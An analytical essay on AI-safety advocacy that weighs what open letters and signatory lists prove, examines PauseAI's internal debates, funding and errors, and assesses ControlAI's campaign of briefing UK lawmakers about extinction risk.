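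The statement's brevity helped attract these signatories but also limited what their signatures could achieve. A company head could sign without changing anything at the company, because calling something a priority doesn't commit anyone to a particular measure. Critics such as Gebru also objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

Politicians took up the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it aloud to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety about a week after the statement appeared. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before its release, so the statement can't have been the only cause. It seems to have helped make extinction a respectable subject for politicians, though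 it contained no policy proposals.

### What a list of names proves

The list of signatories published in May 2023 showed that some eminent researchers worried about extinction from AI. Before then, an official could have believed that only cranks did. A few such names are enough to refute that belief, because one counterexample disproves the claim that no serious researcher is worried.

A list of signatories is almost no evidence of what share of researchers agree. O'Donovan and colleagues found 99,516 people to invite to their survey of AI researchers. Even if all 350 early signatories had belonged to that group, they would have made up 0.35% of it. The share who agreed with the sentence could then have been anywhere from that to nearly 100%. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the sentence, never heard of it, disliked one word or worried about their employer.

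Estimating the share of researchers who hold a view requires a survey, because the number of people asked is known. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than half of the 1,580 respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Non-response can skew surveys too, but readers can at least see how many people didn't reply.

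Organisers can also easily collect impressive names for opposite causes. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Google and OpenAI were among the dozens of other signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A politician who relied on eminent names could find enough to justify either tighter or looser rules.

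### A ban that researchers could help to end

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did many people with no expertise in AI, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

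Signatories of the call to ban superintelligence defer to researchers about when the ban may end, but they do not wait for researchers to agree that it should begin. A critic could fairly ask why consensus matters for ending the ban but not for starting it. The best answer is that banning safe superintelligence would only delay its benefits, while building lethal superintelligence could not be undone. Someone who accepts that reasoning will want the ban to be the default while researchers disagree, though someone who thinks delay would lead to many deaths may want the opposite default.

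The clause settles very little about how to treat disagreement, which is what governments face. The statement does put the burden of convincing others on people who want to build superintelligence. That burden would fall on campaigners if they first had to show a consensus that it was dangerous.

The two conditions sensibly split the decision between researchers, who would judge safety, and the public, who would judge whether they wanted superintelligence at all. Even complete scientific agreement could not end the ban by itself. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or should never be built. On that evidence, neither condition had been met, and the ban would have begun immediately.

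The first condition is hard to apply. If "broad" meant 90%, 11% of researchers could keep the ban in place forever. The result would also depend on whether the poll covered everyone who publishes on AI or only those who study safety. And "will be done safely" is partly a prediction about whether companies will be careful and governments will check, and AI researchers have no special authority on that.

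Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague for anyone to turn into policy, and asked how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without building it. Research on weaker systems could supply some evidence, but perhaps not enough to convince every sceptic. A workable law would have to name a body to assess the evidence, as governments gave the IPCC the job of assessing climate research. The statement has 100,000 signatures, but no major government has adopted the ban it calls for.

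### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". They do not name a law or tell investors what to do.

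The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), understated the center's role, describing it as joining "a rare coalition". Six days later, in the center's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the center had led the statement. The difference matters when weighing the signatures, because a coalition that forms by itself is better evidence of widespread alarm than one an organiser recruits.

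The website displayed 92 names as of 18 November. On a generous count, fewer than a third belong to people who research or build AI. Three of the people listed won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but this gives them no special insight into a company's conduct. Oliver Hart, an economist, is better placed to judge that conduct than most AI researchers, since he won a Nobel prize for work on contracts and the statement is largely about broken promises.

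Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". He was exaggerating only slightly. The signatories include Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the "AI-doomer" slant of AI Impacts' survey.

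Soares and Verdon can hardly both object to racing, but the text contains several complaints, and someone could sign it while caring about only one. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is especially open to different readings. The center complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, but someone who dislikes those bills could read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Supporters of open-weight models also have a grievance, because Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign Huang's letter.

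The joint signature is therefore decent evidence for the narrow claim that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image, because people with such different views are less likely to share a mistake. That evidence is weaker because several signatories run or co-founded AI businesses, which gives them a reason to criticise a competitor whether or not the charges are true. The joint signature is not evidence that accelerationists now think AI is dangerous, and a headline such as "AI leaders unite to warn of extinction" would misreport them.

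The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) shows how quickly such distinctions can disappear. The institute, two of whose leaders signed the statement, opens with "Experts agree" that the pursuit of recursive self-improvement will rapidly create systems people cannot control. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, adds that "most experts" expect to lose control of AI that improves itself. The institute cites no survey for either claim. It also attributes to the statement a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published text, perhaps because it came from an earlier draft.

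Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it gives rivals a reason to compete on safety by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. At the share launch, Amodei said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

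This partly answers the charge of hypocrisy. Someone can consistently think a technology is dangerous and still build it, if others would otherwise build it less carefully. That defence depends on whether Anthropic makes its rivals more careful or mainly makes them hurry, and neither the signatories nor the company offers much evidence either way. The defence does not address the charge about pledges. Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, though "quietly" overstates it, since CNN covered the change at the time.

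About 430 people had signed the letter by the evening after publication, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than a thousand had signed by 24 November. Investors still put a record $81.3 billion into the offering.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. draws a distinction that is useful for judging such organisers. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, while an "honest broker" sets out the available options and their probable consequences and leaves the choice to others. Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but he criticises "stealth" advocacy, in which people argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

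By this test, connecting researchers with the public does not make an organiser an honest broker. None of the four texts compares a pause with licensing, liability or doing nothing. The extinction statement comes nearest because it leaves the choice of policy open, but it doesn't explain the options. The calls for a pause and a ban, and the attack on Anthropic, are open advocacy. Aguirre's "most experts believe" is closer to stealth advocacy, because it presents a contested forecast as the profession's finding within an argument for a policy.

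The Center for AI Safety's role has changed considerably since 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed its statement. In 2026 it organised a statement against his company. The center may have judged Anthropic correctly, but company leaders will probably be slower to sign its next statement. An organiser who wants competitors and critics to keep signing together has to stay out of most of their disputes, including some in which one side is right.

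### When the model fits

A connector supplies a link between researchers and an audience, so the model fits only when that link is what's missing. Four things have to be true:

- Researchers agree on a claim definite enough to use. If they don't, the organiser has to pick a side, and that choice is the organiser's own judgement.
- The audience trusts the researchers. Otherwise their names add nothing.
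- They are willing to speak publicly. If they aren't, the audience has to take the organiser's word for what they think.
- They lack access that the organiser has. If they can already reach the audience, they don't need a broker.

| | Agreement on a usable claim | Reason to trust the signatories | Speaking publicly | What the organiser supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter | Weak: signatories had different reasons, and cited researchers objected | Mixed: leading researchers, but also fake names | Yes | Press attention |
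| Extinction statement | Strong on the risk, absent on policy | Fairly strong, though some signatories ran AI companies | Yes | A shared text and date |
| Superintelligence statement | Unclear how many researchers want a ban | Strong for the researchers, weak for the celebrities | Yes | An audience beyond people who follow AI |
| MisAnthropic Statement | Agreement about one company, not about the risk | Mixed: relevant experts, but also competitors | Yes | A shared text and date |

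Open letters easily meet the third condition because signing is public, but the condition still matters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that "many researchers I know" think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. He may be right about what they think, but readers can't check how many researchers he means or what they know. With a signed statement, readers can at least look up the signatories.

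The fourth condition needs changing, because researchers who are already famous and well connected can still need an organiser to coordinate them. The Center for AI Safety gave several hundred people a way to speak at the same moment, including Sam Altman and Amodei, who did not need its help to meet a prime minister. The center said the statement was meant to create "common knowledge", a situation in which people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. A young researcher who privately worries about extinction may stay quiet for fear of looking foolish, but can speak up after seeing Hinton's name and knowing that colleagues have seen it too. In Gould and Fernandez's terms, this makes the organiser a "coordinator", someone who links members of a single group with one another.

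Each year the public relies less on organisers to learn that some researchers are worried about AI. In June 2026 two Anthropic authors warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* disputes that reading, and compares the company's warnings with Altman's support for regulation in 2023, which OpenAI's later lobbying undercut. Both sides accepted that a leading AI company was publicly describing its own technology as dangerous. The public no longer needs an organiser to learn of the worry, but it could use help working out what should follow from it. To give that help, a campaigner has to make claims that no list of researchers has agreed on.

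## PauseAI: leaving policy to experts but not the decision to campaign

Holly Elmore and Rob Miles joined a protest outside Meta's San Francisco offices on 29 September 2023, but only Elmore was comfortable making claims of that kind. She was organising protests for a pause and now runs PauseAI US, while Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. His sign read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he fully endorsed would fit on a sign. A forum user later brought them together to discuss it, and Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob published the conversation as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

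### How sure a protester needs to be

Miles asked how anyone could be confident enough in anything to give it the energy activism seems to require. He didn't know which policy was best, and it felt "almost dishonest" to yell for one he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse.

A 20% chance that a pause would do harm isn't enough reason to skip a protest. If there is an 80% chance that it would help, a pause is worth backing on average unless the harm would be more than four times as large as the benefit (0.8 / 0.2). Miles's worry about honesty is harder to answer, since yelling conveys a certainty that he didn't have. But "Pause AI" is a demand, and people often make demands while unsure of them. An unsure protester would be dishonest if they denied having doubts when a reporter asked.

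Miles came to accept that pausing was better than not pausing. He still doubted that campaigning for a pause would improve the world, because people in politics get too little feedback to tell which of their theories are right. Elmore mentioned a fellow organiser who wasn't sure that a pause was good but was more confident that campaigning for one was. Both positions are coherent because policy and tactics are separate questions. The organiser's position is more awkward, since he was asking people to march for a policy he doubted.

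Miles also suspected that inventions change society more than activists do. He thought reliable birth control had probably done more for women than campaigning, and that cheap meat substitutes would do more for animals than vegans would. These examples don't fit a pause very well, because in each one a new product makes the right thing easier to do, and no invention is likely to make it profitable for AI companies to stop.

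Elmore had been involved in animal advocacy all her life, but when people in AI safety dismissed political campaigning, she assumed she was missing something because she knew little about machine learning. She later regretted having gone along with them for so long, saying, "I think I just deferred too much." She was right that knowing how to build or study AI doesn't make someone an expert on protest. She could therefore make up her own mind about campaigning, but that doesn't show campaigning would work.

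### What a slogan leaves out

Miles thought a campaign that wants wide support might have to sacrifice some correctness. Elmore replied that it gives up only specificity, and that "Less specific statements can still be true or clear." Elmore's logic is sound. "A ten-year pause on the largest models would be good" implies "some kind of pause would be good", so the less specific claim is more likely to be true.

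But listeners fill in the missing details themselves, so two people who knew the subject well could both support the slogan and want quite different things from it. Miles pointed out that people might take "Pause AI" to mean halting all AI, including narrow systems that could save many lives. Elmore said she thought she did mean pausing both development and deployment, whereas Miles believed that most AI was good and would stay good for a while.

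Elmore also conceded that she wasn't very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI that was biased towards danger, because she could say only so much and put the warning first. That is a reasonable choice of priorities, but it means accepting that the audience will end up with a less accurate view of AI as a whole.

Adding detail also causes problems. The protesters at Meta had a narrower message, that the company should not share its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Elmore thought this was simple and was astonished by how many people misunderstood it. One person on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's.

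### Who has to prove what

Elmore mainly wanted to shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who currently have to prove that AI is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it is safe before they build it. Drug companies already work under a similar rule. Where the burden should fall depends largely on which mistake would be worse. That is a value judgement, so campaigners don't have to wait for AI researchers to make it.

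The case for putting the burden on developers is strong if a powerful AI's early mistakes could be irreversible, and AI researchers do know more than campaigners about that factual question. Miles thought that society's usual way of handling new technology, in which companies release a product, people complain about its faults, and the companies fix them, worked for most AI. He thought that making every company prove in advance that its system had no problems would leave many other problems unsolved for longer. Elmore asked what would happen if a powerful AI's first mistakes were too big to correct, and Miles agreed that an AI pursuing its own goals would be a different kind of technology.

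Developers would also need a standard they could meet. Elmore wasn't sure there was any safe way to find out whether advanced AI is safe. If there isn't, her rule is a permanent ban, although she said she expected any pause to end eventually. Miles noted that nothing is completely safe, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Elmore thought advocacy could avoid this question because most people are risk-averse. That works for protesters, but whoever drafts the law has to specify how much risk is acceptable.

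Miles also worried about what campaigning does to the people who do it. He compared careful thinking to work in a semiconductor factory's clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. Someone who words a claim to persuade others may forget having done so and start to believe the distorted version. Elmore thought that people could switch between the two ways of speaking, and that her critics worried too much about contamination. In the end, Miles did not want to campaign himself but wanted somebody to do it.

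### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI's leaders also think that different people should do these jobs. In their 2026 account of the organisation's purpose, da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once and tends to stall if one is missing.

| Role | What people in it do | Who fills it on AI, in PauseAI's view |
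| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen | Understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal | The public, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and communicators such as Miles |
| Reformer | Work inside institutions, brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Change agent | Organise citizens so that politicians notice them | PauseAI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anger at AI |

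Most people would probably call PauseAI's members rebels, because they hold protests. Its leaders say the protests are meant to show how many people care and how seriously, and they try to make the protests look mainstream. They admit that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb. The scheme also suits PauseAI, which is asking for money, because it makes PauseAI's work look indispensable.

Da Rui and Fournes list five things that a pause would need. PauseAI works on three of them, which are visible public support, political will in several major powers, and the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action. It leaves the other two, agreement among elites that pausing is responsible and a technical and legal framework that is ready to use, mostly to experts and policy groups.

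PauseAI's case for organising voters begins with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. She hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because no constituent has written to her about AI. PauseAI got a similar response from a real member, Saskia Bricmont, in Brussels in February 2026. She agreed with the group but asked for more public support. A commenter from CeSIA, the French think tank, objected that the US administration had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without visible public pressure. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, conceded that politicians sometimes act without such pressure, but said that if a president does something overnight without public support, another can undo it just as quickly.

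### Deferring to people who already agree

Fournes told the same commenter that PauseAI would defer to policy groups "as long as we share a similar enough world model". He was talking about how to present a pause to officials, a question of tactics. PauseAI had already chosen the pause as its demand.

The condition is reasonable because an expert's policy advice depends on how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand will sensibly recommend a modest transparency law. That advice may be excellent, but it addresses a different problem from the one PauseAI is worried about. Similarly, someone hiring a lawyer wants advice on how to win the case, but looks for a lawyer who thinks it is worth bringing.

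The condition tends to exclude policy specialists who think a pause is a mistake, because they often hold a different view of the risk and so don't share the "world model". PauseAI can then learn from specialists how to pursue a pause but will rarely hear from one who thinks it shouldn't. If every adviser had to agree about the danger beforehand, their agreement that a pause is needed is weak evidence for it. PauseAI could reduce this problem by requiring only that advisers take catastrophic risk seriously, which would admit people who do but prefer other measures.

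PauseAI's campaigners don't simply defer to researchers on the facts either. In September 2026 they took the Anthropic researcher's extinction estimate of more than 10% to a protest outside Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that without a pause, "10 per cent is somewhat optimistic". He was open about this and is entitled to his own estimate, but he was treating the figure from one of the more worried researchers as a lower bound. The median expert in the large forecasting panel put the risk far below 10%.

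The division of labour also weakened that month. Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the publicity convinced PauseAI's leaders that they had days to act. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged people working in AI safety to put all their energy into contacting politicians and journalists. Fournes also asked President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and asked the British prime minister to convene a summit on such a treaty. These requests left the drafting to others, but choosing which leader should ask whom for what is a large part of making policy. PauseAI had already said that, with more money, it would hire a policy director to make its demands rigorous.

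Fournes was also advising researchers on how to spend their time. A few days away from research would be a small sacrifice if the opportunity was real. But researchers who followed the advice because PauseAI knows more about politics would have been deferring to campaigners on tactics.

### PauseAI's record and its money

PauseAI is a small organisation that, by its own figures, does a lot with little money. Da Rui and Fournes report that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, had national groups in more than fifteen countries, and received around 200 volunteer applications a month. A handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023, and 300 joined a February 2026 march in London that it organised with other groups. Its German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement calling for red lines on AI. The Future of Life Institute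 spent $17 million in 2024, according to Fournes, about 28 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

PauseAI US separately counts more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. Elmore put its projected 2026 budget at about $440,000.

All of this measures activity, and it is much harder to tell whether it has brought a pause closer. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that after the London march, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A commenter who was there disputed this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march began. If this one person's memory is accurate, PauseAI's leaders mistook the organisers' plan for a change in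 public opinion.

A potential donor raised a broader doubt. Companies in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China build the most advanced AI, and PauseAI itself operates in neither country. The donor guessed that American campaigning was about three times as likely to lead to a treaty as Australian campaigning, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that they can't lobby Congress, and that countries on good terms with both powers might be able to propose a deal without it looking like surrender. Both points seem fair, and they support funding campaigns in several countries, though probably with more of the money going to the American ones.

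In June 2026, PauseAI's leaders said their money would run out in October. Fournes soon reported a donation that would cover about two more months, and said PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if the rest of the funding it needed didn't arrive. In September, Foot reported, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, although sign-ups don't fund salaries.

The movement was still protesting after October. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported "hundreds" of people marching in London that weekend, probably at the same event. But PauseAI UK ran the London march and has to raise its own money, so the turnout is weak evidence of the international organisation's finances. Miller put the British group's costs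 at about £100,000 a year and said the international organisation could cover them only until the middle of 2026. PauseAI UK has told donors it had around three months of funding left. The international organisation does not appear to have announced whether it closed its own funding gap.

### Old thresholds on the website

In 2025 a critic on an AI safety forum listed proposals on PauseAI's website that seemed far too strict. One would have required government approval to train models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's GPT-2 was already larger than that in 2019. Another would have banned models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, unless developers could guarantee that they were safe. GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023, so the ban would have paused development at roughly that level.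 By 2025 many models had scored higher without doing any obvious harm.

A supporter replied that the page was probably out of date and that PauseAI meant to leave existing AI alone and regulate anything stronger. Another pointed to research on protests, including about four natural experiments, and argued that some hard-to-defend claims on a website don't make a peaceful movement fail. The critic answered that people might still not want to be associated with claims they thought were false.

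The people who read the thresholds include the researchers and policy specialists whose help PauseAI says it needs, even if the second supporter is probably right that few voters do. Elmore's defence of slogans doesn't apply here, since a website has room for detail. PauseAI leaves the drafting to specialists, so it could have asked one of them to keep the page up to date, or removed the numbers.

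The same critic thought that PauseAI's page on risks looked like a list of everything bad that anyone had said about AI. The first supporter saw it as a way of leading readers gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction. Miles had warned about this approach in 2023, arguing that opponents have to answer or ignore a single strong claim, but if a campaigner makes three, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win.

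### The wrong document

PauseAI US made a more serious mistake before a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office, which PauseAI dates to 12 February 2024. OpenAI had recently changed its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and had then taken on work with the Pentagon. Elmore decided to demand that OpenAI reverse the change, but in the press release she wrote that the company had changed its charter, which sets out its basic principles. Breaking the charter would have been much more serious than changing the usage policy.

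When Elmore noticed the error, she told the protesters in their group chat, spent hours tracking down copies of it, and added notes saying what the earlier version had got wrong. She went ahead with the protest, which she had planned before the military story broke. One attendee accused her of misleading the public. He wanted effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, to create a way to prevent such unilateral action. Elmore once belonged to that movement, as many people in the AI safety community do.

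Her account of the mistake supports Miles's worry about contamination. She wrote that hearing herself repeat the wrong word had half convinced her that OpenAI really had broken its charter. Her case differs slightly from what Miles described, because she hadn't chosen the word to be persuasive, but repetition had the same effect. Her response also supports her own view that a campaigner can recover from such an error, since she corrected it publicly and more thoroughly than many newspapers would have.

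Elmore refused to put PauseAI US under effective altruism's norms. "Our programming does not need EA approval and is not seeking it," she wrote. That seems right, because a protest group answers to its supporters and to the people it accuses, and many members of the movement that wanted to supervise her had friends or jobs at the companies she was protesting against. She also said that she had failed to meet her own standards of accuracy. A campaigner who sets her own standards needs someone else to check whether she has met them. Volunteers had proofread the press release without noticing the mistake, and she planned to have her first employee check everything in future, though someone with no stake in the protest might be a better choice.

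### Attacks on individuals

Elmore's critics also complain about how she treats people. In the comments on PauseAI's 2026 fundraising appeal, one critic said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He had asked both organisations to oppose this and said neither had.

Staff at PauseAI US defended her. One argued that people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise, so it is useful for somebody to tell them the work is wrong. A potential donor who read through her posts mostly agreed, and thought it useful for people to consider whether they or their friends were complicit in something bad. Another commenter called the staff's answers a deflection, because the complaint was about personal attacks on people who didn't work at AI companies.

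Elmore doesn't need anyone's permission to say that building dangerous AI is immoral, because researchers have no special authority over that moral judgement. But some of the people she criticises brief officials and write policy, and a campaign that relies on specialists for that work will have more trouble getting it done if they refuse to help.

Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI US as a distinct organisation with different leaders and a different approach, but the shared name makes it hard to separate the two groups' reputations. Elmore writes in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that PauseAI is "the overarching name of the movement" and that PauseAI US is a separate legal entity within it. One commenter told the international organisation that whatever either group does will reflect on both, and that only a new name would change this.

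### Ngo's worry about the research culture

Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that pause campaigns could damage AI safety research. He described two possible futures. In the first, the AI safety community comes to know the most about the latest systems. The best young researchers join it for the interesting conversations, and when the public demands regulation, governments can hire from a large pool of competent people who take the risks seriously.

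In the second future, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of those who know the technology best. Campaigners oppose useful safety research because it might also make AI more powerful, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear energy, and the resulting laws have many gaps. Ngo mentioned a friend in machine learning who was told at an AI safety event that he was "worse than Hitler". He admitted that he was exaggerating both futures. He wanted people to campaign in a way that kept the first future possible, not to stop campaigning.

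One reply was that a friendly research community might make slow progress on safety while drawing talented people into the race to build AI, whereas environmentalists have won major laws and helped bring hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Ngo answered that safety research is much harder to speed up with money than solar power. Another reply was that the faults of environmentalism took at least five years to develop, so AI might arrive before similar faults could do much harm.

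The evidence since then is mixed. Elmore has written that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, and an attendee of PauseAI US's 2026 conference recorded its position as "We cautiously support some technical safety work." That is fairly close to what Ngo feared. Volunteers in PauseAI's Australian chapter view this work more favorably, and one told a researcher that their meetings with politicians couldn't work without technical research to point to.

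Researchers don't seem to have turned against slowing down. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the 2026 statement asking for tools to control the pace of development. Many of them just don't want to be seen with PauseAI. Fournes said that people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from it to protect their position in the middle ground. So campaigning may have led some researchers to avoid PauseAI without reducing their support for a pause, although neither example would include researchers who have already left the AI safety community.

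Campaigners have a good reason to defer to researchers on this one tactical point. AI researchers know what would make them and their colleagues stay away, even though they don't know what persuades voters. People with AIDS similarly knew which drug trials they would refuse to join. Ngo's job gave him a reason to prefer gentle campaigners, so PauseAI would do well to ask researchers outside the companies too.

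## ControlAI: speaking of extinction against the advice of policy experts

PauseAI leaves most briefings of politicians to groups such as ControlAI, which has ignored many policy specialists' advice about what to say in them. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, wrote in February 2026 that these experts thought extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Alfour's evidence that they were wrong is mainly a list of lawmakers who have backed the campaign. The list refutes the claim that these topics were too extreme for politicians, but it doesn't test the experts' advice to use softer ones.

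### Attention, information, action

Alfour describes ControlAI's approach, the Direct Institutional Plan, as a pipeline with four stages. The first is attention, which ControlAI gets through advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians. The second is information, which staff provide by meeting a lawmaker and explaining what superintelligence is, why it could kill everyone and which policies would stop anyone from building it. The third is persuasion, but ControlAI mostly skips it because Alfour thinks lawmakers already care about staying alive and only need to learn of the danger. The last is action, which begins with a request for public support. Alfour would leave "practical compromises" until campaigners have informed all the politicians.

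The policy experts Alfour criticises think politicians are hard to persuade, so they try to look respectable and make modest requests. Alfour thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has told politicians about the risk of extinction. If he is right, one meeting should win over many of them, whereas on the experts' view it should mostly damage the visitor's credibility.

Lawmakers who agree sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which has three short paragraphs. In the first, they note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

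The statement is much milder than the briefings. It reports what experts have said about extinction, but signatories don't have to agree, and it requests something the government had already promised. An MP who found extinction far-fetched could comfortably sign it. ControlAI started with a frightening claim about the risk and a modest policy request, so on policy it was closer to the experts' advice than Alfour's account suggests. Later, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, staff moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

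### From 20 supporters to 125

An early report from the campaign gave about 60 meetings and 20 signatures. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by 8 December 2025, when Booth (2025) covered it in the Guardian. In February 2026, Alfour counted 112 supporters and more than 150 British lawmakers briefed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) puts the total at 125 by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. In August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the British figure as "over 125" and also listed more than 30 lawmakers in Canada.

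Many of these people do not sit in the House of Commons. ControlAI's public list in May named 120 of the supporters:

| Legislature | Named supporters | Members | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 7% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | 5 to 6% |
| Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | 32 | 279 | 11% |

lgonza puts the campaign's share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%, which looks too high. These legislatures had roughly 1,700 members between them, so 125 supporters would be about 7%. Members of the devolved legislatures also can't vote on bills at Westminster.

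Alfour expected the campaign to "snowball", but it slowed from about eight new supporters a month up to February 2026 to four or five a month from then until May. That may be because ControlAI had started asking existing supporters to do more, which takes up the time of the staff who also recruit new ones.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this. By their count ControlAI recruited 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87, and Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 45.

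But the 94 includes peers and devolved members, while the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. If only MPs count, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour and less than half as many as the People's Pledge. That is still a good result for about three full-time lobbyists who began with no contacts in Parliament and a subject most MPs had never heard of.

### Were the experts wrong?

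According to Alfour, the experts said that politicians could not hear about extinction. More than a hundred politicians heard about it and then signed, which refutes that claim even if all of them were unusually receptive. But the advice to use softer topics depends on a different claim, that softer topics would achieve more. ControlAI hasn't tested that claim, because it didn't brief similar lawmakers with a softer message to see how many would sign.

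The closest comparison is with ControlAI's own earlier work. It began with short campaigns on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). It then raised money to focus on superintelligence and extinction, but at first used what Alfour calls traditional methods. He says those methods had unclear results and that things improved noticeably once ControlAI adopted its current plan. Extinction was already its main subject by then, so the improvement followed a change of method. Politicians may have responded more to the personal briefings than to the talk of extinction.

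ControlAI could have tested the experts' advice properly with little effort, by choosing at random which lawmakers heard about extinction first and which heard about nearer harms, and then asking all of them to sign the same statement. With 160 meetings split evenly, the test would have reliably detected only a difference in signing rates of about 20 percentage points or more, but experts who thought that extinction would repel politicians were presumably predicting a large difference.

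The lawmakers who took meetings were also not typical, since they were only about a tenth of the total and many had answered a cold email about the dangers of AI. lgonza reports that 48.5% of those who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate held for all 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 of the 125 supporters. The other 47 or so signed by email or before their meeting began, so a briefing can't have persuaded them. The easiest people to convince tend to sign first, so ten times the budget probably wouldn't bring in 350 MPs (a majority of the Commons), a possibility one commenter on Alfour's article raised.

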